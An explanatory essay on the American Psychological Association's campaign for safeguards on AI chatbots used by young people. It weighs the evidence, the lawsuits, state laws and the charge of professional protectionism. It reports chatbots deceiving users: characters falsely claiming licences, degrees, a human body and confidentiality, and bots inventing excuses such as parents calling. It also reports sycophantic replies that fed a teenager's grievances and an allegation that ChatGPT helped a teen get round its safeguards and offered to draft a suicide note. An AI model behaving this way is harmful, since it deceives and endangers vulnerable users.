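# Criticism and influence of the American Psychological Association's campaign on AI chatbots and youth

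## What has the APA asked for, and from whom?

The American Psychological Association (APA) is the largest organisation of psychologists in the United States. Since December 2024 it has campaigned for safeguards for young people who talk to AI chatbots, above all to chatbots that pose as therapists or friends. Some of these are general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, which companies build for many tasks and not as treatment. Others are AI companions, which play a friend, a partner or a fictional character on services such as Character.AI. The APA has taken its case to regulators, to both houses of Congress and to the companies, as well as to parents, teachers and clinicians. (The American Psychiatric Association, which shares its initials, is a separate body for psychiatrists.)

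The APA is a scientific society and a professional association. Its chief of psychology, Mitch Prinstein, told a Senate subcommittee in *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025) that it represents more than 173,000 psychologists, students and affiliates, including researchers, teachers and clinicians who treat patients for a living. It also lobbies for them. In *AT FIRST I WAS AFRAID, I WAS PETRIFIED* (2025), former APA president Pat DeLeon relays a report from the APA's chief advocacy officer that the Psychology PAC, a political action committee, had reached a record 738 members and raised $93,000, a small sum by Washington standards.

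The APA also combines science and advocacy in single documents. Three staff members led the work on its *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025). One runs health care innovation, one runs scientific knowledge, and the third is deputy chief of advocacy. In a health advisory, the APA and a panel of experts summarise research and make nonbinding recommendations. Chatbots imitate, at little or no cost, a service that psychologists in private practice sell, so the APA, which represents psychologists, has a stake in the outcome as well as expertise on the subject.

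The APA's requests concern honesty, design and knowledge. It wants no chatbot to claim to be a licensed professional. It asks companies to fit their products to the development of young users. It also wants testing before release and public money for research. Consumer law already forbids deception, so a rule against fake credentials requires little proof of psychological harm, but a rule about how warm or agreeable a chatbot may be requires much more.

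### The letter and the presentation to the FTC

The campaign began with the honesty request, which the APA's chief executive, Arthur Evans, made in a December 2024 letter to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that acts against unfair or deceptive business practices. Harrison Dupré reports in *American Psychological Association Urges FTC to Investigate AI Chatbots* that two lawsuits against Character.AI prompted the letter. The mother of a 14-year-old who died by suicide brought one of them in Florida. The other, in Texas, included the complaint that characters presented as psychologists and therapists broke the laws against practising without a licence.

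Evans asked the FTC to investigate, writing that chatbots that pose as qualified psychologists seem "to fit squarely within the mission of the FTC". According to DeLeon's summary of the letter, the bots misrepresented their education, training and licensure, and may fall outside state licensing laws altogether because they are not human. This partly explains why Evans wrote to the FTC, which can act against a company, rather than to a licensing board, which disciplines people. Harris (2025) quotes further complaints from the letter that these products are "not FDA-cleared digital health tools", that federal health privacy law does not cover them, and that nobody has to show that they work. Evans also warned of a "profoundly adverse societal effect", but two lawsuits are not enough evidence for such a broad claim.

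The narrower claim was easy to check and proved correct. Harrison Dupré opened a chat with a Character.AI therapist character that had logged more than a million conversations. The character claimed to have a Harvard degree, a licence and a human body, despite a disclaimer on the page that it was not a real person.

Evans presented a broader case to an FTC panel in February 2025. The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) reported a warning that chatbots "masquerading" as therapists are programmed to reinforce a user's thinking rather than challenge it. Evans told The New York Times that the companies use algorithms "antithetical to what a trained clinician would do", a remark that also appears in Becker's Behavioral Health's *Psychologists sound alarm over AI ‘therapists’*. An order against false credentials would not fix this design problem, because a chatbot could carry an honest label on every screen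 and still agree with everything a distressed teenager types.

### The advisory on adolescents, June 2025

Four months later, the American Psychological Association (APA) made design its main subject in *Artificial Intelligence and Adolescent Well-being* (2025), which covers much more than chatbots, including predictive text and software that helps decide school admissions. The APA addressed it to parents, educators, policymakers, technology companies and adolescents, and defined adolescence as roughly ages 10 to 25. If the advice were turned into rules, a safeguard for "adolescents" in this sense would cover many adults.

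Kaminske, in *AI and Adolescent Well-Being*, goes through the ten groups of recommendations. Several deal with simulated relationships and the difference between products for adults and for young people. The APA asks companies to set age-appropriate defaults, reduce persuasive design, keep humans available for oversight and support, and test rigorously. Chatterjee (2025), in *A new health advisory calls on AI developers to protect young people*, picks out two concrete measures: periodic notices that the user is talking to a bot, and prompts to seek out real people. Other recommendations cover harmful content, privacy, the use of young people's faces and voices, parental controls, and lessons in AI literacy. In the last group, the APA calls for research, including studies that follow young people over time and designs that can separate cause from correlation.

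The APA mostly words its requests as things that "should" happen. *How AI Can Impact Adolescent Well-Being* (Gallagher, 2025) quotes the advisory as saying that AI for young people "should incorporate age-appropriate safeguards", with design choices that differ from those for adults. The APA also acknowledged that AI can help students to brainstorm, organise and summarise, and research indicates that this makes key concepts easier to understand and retain. It assumed that teenagers will keep asking AI about health. *What should we do about kids and AI?*, from psychologist Jacqueline Nesi's newsletter Techno Sapiens, restates the health advice as a demand for accurate answers, regular warnings that AI does not replace a doctor, and encouragement to talk to an adult.

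### Two testimonies to Congress, September 2025

In September 2025 the APA put its requests to legislators twice within two weeks, in noticeably different tones. On 3 September Vaile Wright, its senior director of health care innovation, testified before a House health subcommittee at a hearing on opportunities for AI in medicine. Much of the testimony is favourable. Wright praised software that reduces clinicians' paperwork by writing up therapy notes, and digital therapeutics, which are treatment programs for conditions such as insomnia. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, already oversees these programs. Wright said therapeutic chatbots can offer help to people "who might otherwise receive none", though they work best and most safely alongside a professional.

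Wright repeated the complaint about Character.AI, adding that one character that presented itself as a psychologist had taken part in more than 4.9 million chats. Wright said the APA had asked the FTC to investigate and had urged the Consumer Product Safety Commission to look into such products as well. The requests to Congress included a ban on false professional credentials, constant disclosure that the user is talking to an AI, and independent validation of health claims. Wright also asked for clear rules on who is responsible for the harm when a chatbot gives bad advice.

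Prinstein spoke more sharply on 16 September, at a Senate subcommittee hearing on the harm from chatbots. The main worry was now young people's relationships with the chatbots themselves. Prinstein said that time with a chatbot displaces practice with other people, and that constant agreement exploits a craving for approval that develops earlier in the teenage brain than self-control does. Prinstein also said that some bots trick users outright, for instance by claiming that their own parents have called them to dinner. Prinstein gave a similar warning about talking toys for children under six, but allowed that such toys might offer "unique learning and developmental opportunities" if companies built them with children's well-being in mind.

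Both witnesses cited the June advisory as saying that young people need different products from adults, but the tone had changed between their testimonies. AI systems for adults are "not necessarily appropriate for youth" in the House testimony but "fundamentally inappropriate for youth" in the Senate testimony, where Prinstein called the message unequivocal. The advisory passage that Gallagher quotes is closer to the House wording, so a reader who knows only the Senate testimony will think the APA's experts took a harder line than that passage supports.

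### The advisory on chatbots and wellness apps, November 2025

The November advisory addresses mental health and covers users of all ages. One of its eight recommendations concerns young people and other vulnerable groups. The American Psychological Association sorted products into three classes: general-purpose chatbots, wellness apps that use generative AI, and wellness apps without AI. It put Character.AI in the same class as ChatGPT because neither company claims to treat anyone, but people turn to both products for support.

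The APA's argument centres on this gap between purpose and use. The FDA regulates a product as a medical device when its maker makes medical claims. A company that calls its chatbot entertainment, or its app a wellness product, stays outside that system even if many of its customers are depressed. The APA therefore asked federal policymakers to write standards for each class of product "regardless of intent", and to fill the gaps in FDA oversight, possibly through a new body or a joint effort by several agencies. That month, Wright raised the subject in a presentation to the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee (Wright, 2025, in *The Impact of GenAI on Digital Mental Health Medical Devices*). RAPS, which covers regulatory affairs, reported that a speaker from the American Psychiatric Association echoed Wright's worry about one-sided attachments to chatbots and wanted "more restrictions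 on these models".

The APA advised users not to rely on chatbots or wellness apps for psychotherapy. It said these tools may serve as a "supportive adjunct, not substitute" for a continuing relationship with a therapist. It asked developers to add prompts to take breaks, limit the chatbot's memory so that it does not create the illusion of a continuous relationship, make its manner less human, and build in tested routes to human help in a crisis.

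The APA's concessions are longer here than anywhere else in the campaign. It acknowledged that people turn to chatbots because care is scarce and expensive, and that for some young people in unsafe homes a chatbot may be the only private outlet. It cited studies in which using tools built for mental health was associated with lower self-reported stress, loneliness, depression and anxiety. Those studies did not include general-purpose chatbots. The APA wrote that research on general-purpose chatbots has used methods that "do not allow for strong conclusions", which should limit confidence in claims of harm as much as in claims of benefit.

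In 2026 the APA turned to patients and their therapists. It surveyed more than 1,200 psychologists, and 77 percent said their patients were using AI, according to Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI*. In June it issued a guide for patients. Epocrates' *APA issues guide on safer patient AI use in mental health* (2026) reports that the guide advised people to verify what a chatbot tells them and to limit their use so that it does not crowd out sleep, work or company. The APA has also become a partner of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

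### How strong the requests are

The wording hardened between June and November 2025, and it is hardest where the APA addressed legislators.

| Request | To Congress, September 2025 (Prinstein) | To developers and policymakers, November 2025 (American Psychological Association) |
|---|---|---|
| No false credentials | "make it illegal for any AI chatbot to misrepresent itself as a licensed professional" | "Enact clear legislation that prohibits AI chatbots from posing as licensed professionals" |
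| Design for young or vulnerable users | "Protections for young people must be the default, not an option" | Tools "must also incorporate design features that reduce the risk of emotional dependency" |
| Testing | "rigorous, independent, pre-deployment testing" of systems that minors may use | Mental health products "must undergo independent, third-party audits" before release |
| Research | "a significant, sustained federal investment in independent, longitudinal research" | Randomised trials with long-term follow-up, and access to company data |

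The APA did not call for a general ban on chatbots, a ban on AI companions for minors, or a minimum age in either testimony or in its November advice to companies and lawmakers. Wright had said at the start that the APA does not oppose all chatbots and wants to steer people to products that help, Harrison Dupré reported. The APA also did not explain how companies should identify minors, which they need to do to apply protective defaults to them. Whether to ask users their age, estimate it or check documents is contentious.

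Some requests are broader than they first appear. Independent testing for every system that children "may" use would cover nearly every general-purpose chatbot on the market. Prinstein also asked Congress to require that "a qualified human must remain in the loop" in high-stakes uses, including mental health. Read broadly, that requirement would rule out therapy by an unsupervised chatbot, however well the chatbot performed in trials. The request on credentials is narrower than the problem that prompted it. As Prinstein pointed out, most states let anyone use the title "therapist" and restrict only titles such as "psychologist" and "licensed professional counselor". A character called Therapist that claimed no licence might therefore comply with the rule.

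The transcripts alone can justify the honesty request. The design rules depend on the precautionary view that safeguards are justified before anyone has proved harm if the possible harm is serious enough. Prinstein asked senators for the long-term research and the rules at the same time, and told them that "we don't need to wait for long-term studies to act".

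## Does the evidence justify the warnings, or is this another moral panic?

A moral panic is public alarm about a supposed threat that goes beyond the evidence for it. Several writers think one has started over chatbots and teenagers, but most of them are not arguing with the APA. Freethink's *A tragedy, a lawsuit, and the birth of an AI moral panic* makes the most developed version of the charge. It discusses the lawsuit that Megan Garcia brought against Character.AI after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, and criticises the plaintiff, the press and lawmakers, but never mentions the APA. Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* also criticises families' lawsuits. It argues that people want something to blame for a suicide, and have moved from blaming cyberbullying to social media to AI.

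In Freethink's *How consensus can undermine science*, the psychologist Christopher Ferguson argues that statements on media by "professional guilds", including the APA, made the evidence look stronger and more consistent than it was, perhaps because guilds exist to promote their profession. He does not discuss chatbots there. The essay is so similar to Freethink's essay on Setzer that Ferguson may have written both, but the magazine's contributor page, *Christopher Ferguson*, lists the essay on consensus but not the one on Setzer.

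### Songs, games and a chatbot

The Freethink author compares Garcia's suit with earlier ones. In 1985 the parents of a 19-year-old sued Ozzy Osbourne over the song "Suicide Solution". Families later sued the makers of the game EverQuest, the band Judas Priest over alleged subliminal messages, and Netflix over the series *13 Reasons Why*. These suits generally failed, partly because the First Amendment protects songs, games and shows, and partly because the plaintiffs could not show that the work had caused the death.

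The free-speech rulings are little evidence about psychology, because a court can dismiss a case on the grounds that lyrics are protected speech without finding that they are harmless. The comparison is also weaker for chatbots, as the Freethink author partly concedes. Osbourne sang the same words to everyone, whereas a chatbot composes each reply for one user. The judge in Garcia's case, Anne Conway, declined to dismiss it on free-speech grounds because she was "not prepared to hold that [LLM] output is speech". The free-speech group FIRE called that analysis cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, but it was criticizing the court, not psychologists.

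### What Setzer's chatbots wrote

Setzer talked to many characters on Character.AI, but the argument over the transcripts is mostly about one, a romantic companion modelled on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. In the most quoted reply, after Setzer had raised suicide and a fear of pain, the chatbot said this was "not a good reason to not go through with it". The plaintiff and many news reports took this as encouragement. The Freethink author thinks it meant that there are far better reasons to stay alive. The rest of the reply supports this reading: "You can't do that! Don't even consider that!"

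Their last exchange is harder to interpret. Setzer promised to "come home" and asked what would happen if he did so right now, and the chatbot replied, "Please do, my sweet king." The Freethink author suspects that the software was only continuing a fantasy. *A Teen in Love With a Chatbot Killed Himself* (Barron, 2025) reports that the two had used the phrase "come home" since late 2023, and that the talk had soon turned back to romance. That makes the innocent reading more likely, but it also means that for months the chatbot had been pleading with a lonely boy to hurry.

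The Freethink author has the stronger argument on whether the chatbot urged Setzer to kill himself. But Garcia also claims in her suit that Character.AI is a defective product that made her son dependent on it, and Barron's chronology fits that claim. Setzer downloaded the app in April 2023, quit basketball that summer, received his first demerit at the school in August, the day after a very long session, and received seven more in October alone. The Freethink author dismisses the sexual content as likely to prejudice a jury and does not address dependence.

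The chronology does not prove dependence either. A human therapist saw Setzer five times in late 2023 and diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. Depression can lead a teenager to use a chatbot, and using one can also make depression worse. The parties settled in January 2026, according to the blogger llwyrnsloop in *The Satanic Panic Found a Chat Window*, so no jury will decide between these accounts.

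The APA's complaint was about other characters, which posed as therapists. When Evans cited the case to the FTC panel, The Salt Lake Tribune described a boy who died after "interacting with a character claiming to be a licensed therapist". Garcia says that one character claimed to have been licensed since 1999. But the Tribune's wording suggests that the false therapist contributed to the death, and the chats that Barron quotes do not show that. One "therapist" responded to Setzer's loneliness with platitudes. Another, when Setzer mentioned suicide, replied "Please don't" and suggested family, friends or a hotline.

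Garcia (2025) blurred the distinction in Senate testimony by describing a single "companion" that was both a romantic partner and a psychotherapist falsely claiming to be licensed. Garcia also said the chatbot never told Setzer both that it was not human and that he needed a human's help. The hotline reply does not strictly contradict this, since the character did not admit to being a machine, but the reply was much closer to good practice than the testimony suggests.

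The Texas case fits the APA's argument better. A 17-year-old with autism, identified in court papers as J.F., told a chatbot playing a psychologist about fights with his parents over screen time. "It's like your entire childhood has been robbed from you," it replied. Evans objected to replies like this, which feed a grievance that a clinician would explore.

### The comparison with social media

The APA's June 2025 advisory on AI urged that "we do not repeat the same harmful mistakes made with social media", EducationHQ reports. Yet its first advisory on social media, in 2023, had called the technology "neither inherently harmful nor beneficial to our youth", as quoted in Fox News' *Teens and social media*. The two statements are compatible if the mistake was adding safeguards too late, but they conflict if the 2025 statement means that research has shown social media to be harmful, which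 researchers still dispute.

The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media caused much of the rise in teenage depression and anxiety. Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, responded in a review in *Nature* that most studies find either no association or small and mixed associations. Odgers wrote that when studies do find a link over time, distress often precedes heavier use.

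Researchers disagree about how strongly social media use is linked to depression. A correlation of 0.1 between hours online and depression would account for 1 percent of the variation in depression (0.1 squared). Haidt replies that averages over all teenagers hide larger effects on girls who use social media heavily. Researchers also disagree about whether social media causes harm. In 2024, Ferguson pooled 27 experiments and found an average effect close to zero. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch objected that Ferguson had mixed one-day breaks from social media, when people may miss it, with longer breaks that seemed to help.

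An attempt to measure expert consensus added to the dispute. A team led by the Italian researcher Valerio Capraro started with a list of about 250 experts, and just over 100 took part. In their abstract, the team claimed a fair amount of agreement. Ferguson, who answered the surveys and then withdrew, quotes one co-author who says that Haidt pressed for a clearer statement of consensus than the data warranted. Another co-author found the process transparent and inclusive. According to Ferguson, Haidt then used the paper to argue that policymakers should accept a lower standard of evidence.

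Governments acted while researchers still disagreed. Australia barred under-16s from major social media platforms in December 2025. In October 2026 Vivek Murthy, a former US surgeon general, was still citing social media as the failure that AI policy must not repeat.

Ferguson's distrust of the APA goes back to the debate over violent video games. In 2015 the APA adopted a resolution that linked such games to aggression. In 2020 it warned that attributing violence to games was not scientifically sound, but it still affirmed a small, reliable association with milder aggression such as yelling and pushing. The APA does correct itself, but the episode also shows how easily the public turns a finding about mild aggression into a belief about violence. The public could turn findings about heavy chatbot use into beliefs about suicide in the same way.

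### What the chatbot studies can show

Surveys show little more than that chatbots are a normal part of teenage life. In Scientific American's *How Are AI Chatbots Affecting Teen Development?*, a psychologist who served on the APA's advisory panel cites a survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 by the nonprofit Common Sense. It found that 72 percent had used AI companions, and 19 percent of those users spent at least as much time with them as with real friends. Virginia Division of Legislative Services (2026) cites a Pew survey in which 64 percent of American teenagers used chatbots of any kind. The figure for companions is oddly higher than the figure for all chatbots, presumably because the surveys defined "companion" and "use" differently, so neither figure means much without its definitions.

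Prinstein has surveyed more than 2,000 middle schoolers in one US state, and more than half used chatbots. Two to four children in every classroom said they would rather interact with an AI than a human peer, according to SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026), which draws on Prinstein's interview with NPR. In a class of 25, that is 8 to 16 percent. The survey recorded this preference at one moment, so it does not show whether these children drifted away from friends because of chatbots or turned to chatbots because they had no friends.

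Surveys can also support the optimists. Techdirt's *We Need A More Serious Discussion About Suicide And AI Chatbots* faults the comedian John Oliver for reporting that one in eight young people turn to chatbots for mental health support without mentioning that over 90 percent of those who did found it helpful. The survey covered 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21. However, users would rate an agreeable chatbot as helpful even if the APA is right about the dangers of chatbots agreeing with them.

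Individual cases show what can go wrong, but not how often. According to *ChatGPT killed my son* (Picciano, 2025), the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine allege that ChatGPT taught him to get round its safety features and offered to draft a suicide note. If true, this was a much clearer failure than anything in Setzer's chats with the Daenerys chatbot, and a charitable reading of those chats would not excuse it. *‘Social media on steroids’* (The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, 2026) reports that hundreds of people have contacted Meetali Jain, a lawyer in the Character.AI suits, to blame chatbots for suicides, delusions and dependency. But people who contact a lawyer are not a representative sample of users. If about two-thirds of teenagers use chatbots, and those who die by suicide use them at the ordinary rate, about two-thirds of those who die would have used one even if chatbots had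 no effect.

Tests of chatbot replies are better evidence about the products themselves. In a complaint, the Consumer Federation of America (2025) quoted a Character.AI therapist chatbot that claimed to be a licensed counsellor who had worked in therapy "since 1999", the same year that Garcia remembered. Chatbots on the service also promised confidentiality, although the company's privacy policy lets it use chats for product development and marketing. For the federation's *No license required* (2026), testers held open-ended conversations with five of the most-used generic "therapist" and "psychiatrist" characters. A handful of chats is enough to prove that a false claim occurs, but not to establish how often teenagers see such claims or what happens to those teenagers afterwards.

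Clinicians see each person in more depth, but their evidence covers only people already in treatment. Dolan's *Psychologists warn of a sycophancy trap* (2026) describes the APA's 2026 survey, in which psychologists reported patients using AI for purposes ranging from self-diagnosis to companionship. Other professionals have moved directly to conclusions. The American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry tells parents in *AI Chatbots* (2026) that AI companions "are not safe tools for children". McLean (2026) spoke for more than 1,000 mental health professionals in support of an Oregon bill on AI companions, and The Jed Foundation's *When Young People Turn to AI for Emotional Support* praises the APA's November advisory by name. If these endorsements all rely on the same few studies, they add less support than their number suggests.

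To separate cause from effect, researchers have to follow the same people over time or randomly assign them to different conditions. *AI Technology Panic* (Huang et al., 2024) surveyed 3,843 Chinese adolescents, whose average age was about 13, at two points in time. Poor mental health at the first survey predicted dependence on AI at the second, but dependence did not predict later mental health problems. Odgers describes the same pattern for social media, and it counts against the simplest version of the APA's warning. The study concerned AI in general, so it does not rule out harm from AI companions.

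The best-known randomised trial enrolled only adults. In 2025 researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for four weeks, and varied whether they used text or voice and whether they discussed personal matters. People who chose to use it more reported more loneliness and dependence, and less time with others. But the trial had no group that went without a chatbot, and because the researchers didn't assign the amount of use, lonely people may have chosen to talk more.

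Research on minors who use AI companions is mostly descriptive. One study of 318 Reddit posts by Character.AI users who gave their age as 13 to 17 found accounts of lost sleep, falling grades and withdrawal. Such posts can show what being hooked feels like, but researchers can't use them to estimate how common it is. None of these studies randomly assigned minors to use a companion or go without one and then measured their mental health.

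Some of the public language is much more confident. *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) says in its headline that chatbots "Appear to Be Causing Serious Psychological Harms", but its summary says only that a paper links extensive use to severe outcomes. The APA's magazine introduced *Understanding "AI psychosis"* (2026) with the phrase "AI-induced psychological harm", ten months after the APA's advisory had conceded that research on general-purpose chatbots was too weak for strong conclusions. Even the June 2025 advisory, in the passage Gallagher quotes, moves from possibility to probability within two sentences: teenagers "may struggle" to tell simulated empathy from the real thing, and "consequently" are "likely" to trust AI characters too much. The moral-panic charge does apply to the APA's wording in these cases.

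### An emergency with a research agenda

The same tension was present at a conference at the University of North Carolina in October 2026. *New org weighs AI's impact on mental health* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes a gathering of psychologists, lawyers, parents and advocacy groups. The AI Psychological Research Coalition, which Prinstein's research centre at the university founded with the psychologist Zak Stein and three campaigning organisations, organised the event. The APA sent representatives. "We are in a public health emergency," said Dalia Hashad of the Future of Life Institute, a partner in the event. SmarterArticles reports that the coalition, in its literature review, calls itself "a joint effort to bridge research and advocacy".

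Ferguson's worry about who gets invited applies here, because attendance was by invitation and the guests included the Social Media Victims Law Center, which filed J.F.'s suit. But the alarm extends beyond campaigners. In March 2026, an expert workshop for the World Health Organization recommended that governments treat generative AI use as a public mental health concern.

The AI Psychological Research Coalition's release, *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda* (2026), lists seven areas that participants agreed urgently need study, including mental illness, relationships, "addictive-like" use and child development. These are topics, which no result could prove wrong. The Freethink author sets a stricter standard of hypotheses fixed in advance, decent samples, clinically validated measures and effects that are not trivial.

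Prinstein told senators that time with chatbots displaces practice with other people. This claim could be tested. If it is right, teenagers who lose access to a companion chatbot for two months should spend more time with friends than a comparison group that keeps it. Researchers could agree beforehand how many extra hours would matter, so that the result could count against either side.

### Acting before the proof

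The evidence does not show that chatbots damage young people's mental health in general. People can still support a rule against false credentials, because these are deceptive whether or not they harm anyone. According to The Salt Lake Tribune, the FTC penalised DoNotPay in February 2025 for advertising "the world's first robot lawyer" and barred it from repeating the claim.

Character.AI says in its defence that its characters are fiction and that every chat carries a disclaimer. Jain replies that the disclaimer fails when the conversation contradicts it. A researcher could test this in weeks by asking teenagers whether they think a person or an AI is writing the replies.

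Rules about design need a different justification, based on the harm that waiting could do. A study that follows 13-year-olds to adulthood takes years, and today's products will be gone before it ends. The APA panel member in Scientific American writes "We are still learning" but denies that parents and companies must therefore wait to act. Safeguards also impose burdens, which have to be weighed against their benefits. Let *p* be the probability that companions harm teenagers as feared, *H* the harm that a safeguard would avert if they do, and *C* the burden the safeguard imposes. The expected benefit is *p* × *H*, so the safeguard is worth having when *p* is greater than *C* / *H*.

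The numbers below are invented. They stand for points of well-being across a million teenagers.

| Safeguard | Harm averted if the fear is right (*H*) | Cost (*C*) | Probability needed (*C* / *H*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder that the user is talking to a machine | 500 | 5 | 1% |
| Ban on companions for minors | 5,000 | 2,000 | 40% |

If the probability is 20 percent, the reminder gains 95 points on balance (100 minus 5) and the ban loses 1,000 (1,000 minus 2,000). At 60 percent, the reminder gains 295 points and the ban gains 1,000. The ban scores higher than the reminder once the probability exceeds about 44 percent. So two people can read the same studies, agree that harm is unproven, and both reasonably support the reminder while disagreeing about the ban.

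However, precaution does not justify every rule that imposes a small burden. If teenagers ignore the reminder and it prevents only 4 points of harm, it is not worth its 5-point burden even if the fear is certainly right. If the reminder upsets lonely users and its burden rises to 100 points, the fear would need at least a 20 percent chance of being right, rather than 1 percent, to justify the rule.

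A ban can also hurt young people. Psychiatric Times (2026) reports that when Character.AI restricted users under 18, young people mourned "losing the only 'person' who listens". An opinion article in Psychiatric Times (2025) still calls for children to have no AI "friends" at all. The APA has not asked for that, so critics of bans are mostly disputing other people's proposals.

The APA's requests for a ban on false credentials and for research funding are easy to justify. Disclosure that the user is talking to an AI should be justifiable too, provided that someone checks that the notices work. Showing a hotline number when a user mentions suicide has little downside. Alerting a parent or the emergency services has more serious drawbacks because many users role-play crises they are not living through, as the Freethink author points out, and false alarms use up responders' time.

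Requests that would change chatbots for every user need stronger evidence. Limiting a chatbot's memory or making its manner less human might reduce dependence, or might only make it less useful to a teenager with nobody else to talk to. Companies could find out by randomly assigning these features to users and measuring sleep, mood and time with friends. The demand for independent testing would be easier to defend if it began with companion chatbots. The requirement for human involvement when chatbots are used for mental health needs the strongest evidence, because the burden falls on people who cannot get help from a human.

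## Is the APA protecting psychologists from competition?

The APA's campaign is open to the charge of professional protectionism, the use of safety rules or licensing to shield a profession from competitors. Psychologists in private practice lose income when patients leave for chatbots, and the APA has asked lawmakers to restrict chatbots. If lawmakers agree, psychologists keep their fees, while people who cannot find or afford a therapist may lose the only help available to them. The charge doesn't require dishonesty, because psychologists can sincerely believe that only they do the work safely and still profit from the restrictions.

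Only one of four free-market critiques of state laws on AI therapy says outright that they protect the profession. That one, Reason's *Maybe AI Therapists Will Suck. That Doesn't Mean We Should Ban Them*, quotes the writer Greg Beato, who thinks the Illinois law "clearly protects the mental health establishment". *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear*, from the magazine's publisher, Reason Foundation, criticises Nevada's legislature partly for hearing from social workers but not from anyone who builds the tools. Longe (2025), in *Don’t Follow Nevada’s Mental Health Mistake*, written for the James Madison Institute in Florida, accuses lawmakers in both states of preserving the status quo at patients' expense. R Street Institute's *Mental Health Professionals Should Oversee AI, Not Face Sanctions for Doing So* makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the two laws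 restrict therapists too much. None of the four names the APA, so a case against it has to rest on the APA's own conduct.

### Illinois, Nevada and Utah

Social workers prompted the Illinois law. According to Marketplace's *New Illinois law restricts the use of AI in psychotherapy*, they brought state representative Bob Morgan stories of chatbots giving dangerous advice, including one that told a person with an addiction to take more drugs. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the law in August 2025. It reserves therapy for licensed professionals, who may use AI for tasks such as scheduling, billing and records but may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients. Companies may not market a chatbot as therapy.

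According to Pritzker's press release, the law would protect patients "while also protecting the jobs of Illinois' thousands of qualified behavioral health providers". Politicians rarely admit a protectionist motive so plainly. But this is evidence of the Illinois government's motives, not the APA's, and the law protects psychologists poorly in any case. As R Street Institute points out, a life coach with no licence can still guide a client through a chatbot session in Illinois, while a licensed psychologist cannot.

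Nevada's Assembly Bill 406, which took effect in July 2025, bars companies from offering AI that does the work of a mental health professional. It also limits professionals to using AI for administrative tasks, and carries penalties of up to $15,000. According to the Reason Foundation, a representative of the state's school boards suggested at a hearing that the bill exempt tools a federal regulator had certified as safe. The bill's sponsor considered the idea unfriendly, and the committee left it out. If safety were the only concern, a chatbot with federal approval should have been acceptable. The social workers who testified may have cared about both safety and jobs. AI companies could have argued for the exception but did not attend.

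Utah chose a lighter approach, with disclosure requirements and other safeguards that R Street supports. Disclosure gives psychologists little protection from competition, because a chatbot labeled as a machine can still give advice.

The APA's Vaile Wright told Marketplace that this state-by-state "patchwork approach" would probably continue, and that federal rules would be better. Wright also criticised bans like the one in Illinois for missing one of the biggest problems, that people use ChatGPT and Character.AI for support, since neither claims to be therapy.

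### SB 903 in California

Psychologists had a much larger part in California's Senate Bill 903. The California Psychological Association co-sponsored the bill, which in California means promoting it from outside the legislature. The other sponsors represented marriage and family therapists, behavioural health providers and unionised health workers. The California association is affiliated with the APA but separate from it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903* (2026) does not list the APA among the bill's registered supporters, although it quotes the APA's 2024 letter to the FTC.

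A California law that took effect in January 2026 had already banned AI systems from implying that they hold a health care licence. SB 903 sought to regulate therapy itself. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *SB 903* (2026) analyses the April version, under which nobody could offer psychotherapy, through AI or otherwise, unless a licensed professional conducted it. The narrower version before the Assembly committee in July barred companies from claiming to offer psychotherapy through a companion chatbot, and barred providers from letting AI make treatment decisions on its own. It allowed an AI tool to talk to patients therapeutically if the FDA had approved it for that use, which is close to the exception that Nevada refused.

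The sponsors based their case on quality and safety, writing that AI tools cannot reliably spot a crisis or the subtle cues that clinicians learn to detect. They also listed products that companies advertise as "AI Therapists", which compete with the sponsors' members. The health professions were divided on the bill. The California Medical Association and the California Hospital Association opposed it unless the legislature amended it. They argued that licensing law already prohibits psychotherapy by AI, and that the bill would restrict software that directs patients to the right care. Technology and telehealth companies, which had their own profits at stake, were on the same side.

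The Assembly passed SB 903 by 74 to 1 and the Senate passed it by 40 to 0, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). Earlier that month Newsom had signed SB 1119, which requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots and lets children who suffer actual harm sue, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). California can therefore protect minors from chatbots without adopting SB 903's limits on AI therapy.

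Other state associations are less enthusiastic about such bills. *Bills to regulate AI ‘therapy’ may miss the mark* (Souter, 2026) reports that the chair of the legislative committee of Vermont's psychological association raised concerns about one bill without opposing it outright.

### How well the charge fits the APA

The APA's letter to the FTC contains the best evidence for the charge that it is protecting psychologists from competition. In the letter, Evans argued that licensing exists to protect consumers and that its prohibitions should also apply to chatbots. Those prohibitions cover both calling oneself a psychologist and "attempting to conduct themselves in that way". The first bans a false claim, but the second could stop a chatbot that makes no such claim from doing what psychologists do, even if it does it well.

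Wright's criticism of the Illinois ban is weaker evidence for the APA's defence than it seems, because someone who wanted to shield psychologists would also complain that a ban had missed their most popular competitors. The alternative Wright described is more persuasive. Wright foresees "rigorously tested" mental health chatbots, designed with experts and with humans monitoring the conversations, and thinks they could help fill gaps in care if federal regulators oversaw them. This approach would give new products a way into the market, which Illinois and Nevada mostly deny them.

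A ban on chatbots that call themselves therapy would apply to future apps like Woebot, a therapy chatbot with scripted replies, but not to ChatGPT. In a small trial with 70 college students, those who used Woebot for two weeks had lower depression and anxiety, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Woebot served about 1.5 million people before its maker shut it down in 2025 because of difficulties with FDA authorisation and competition from products like ChatGPT.

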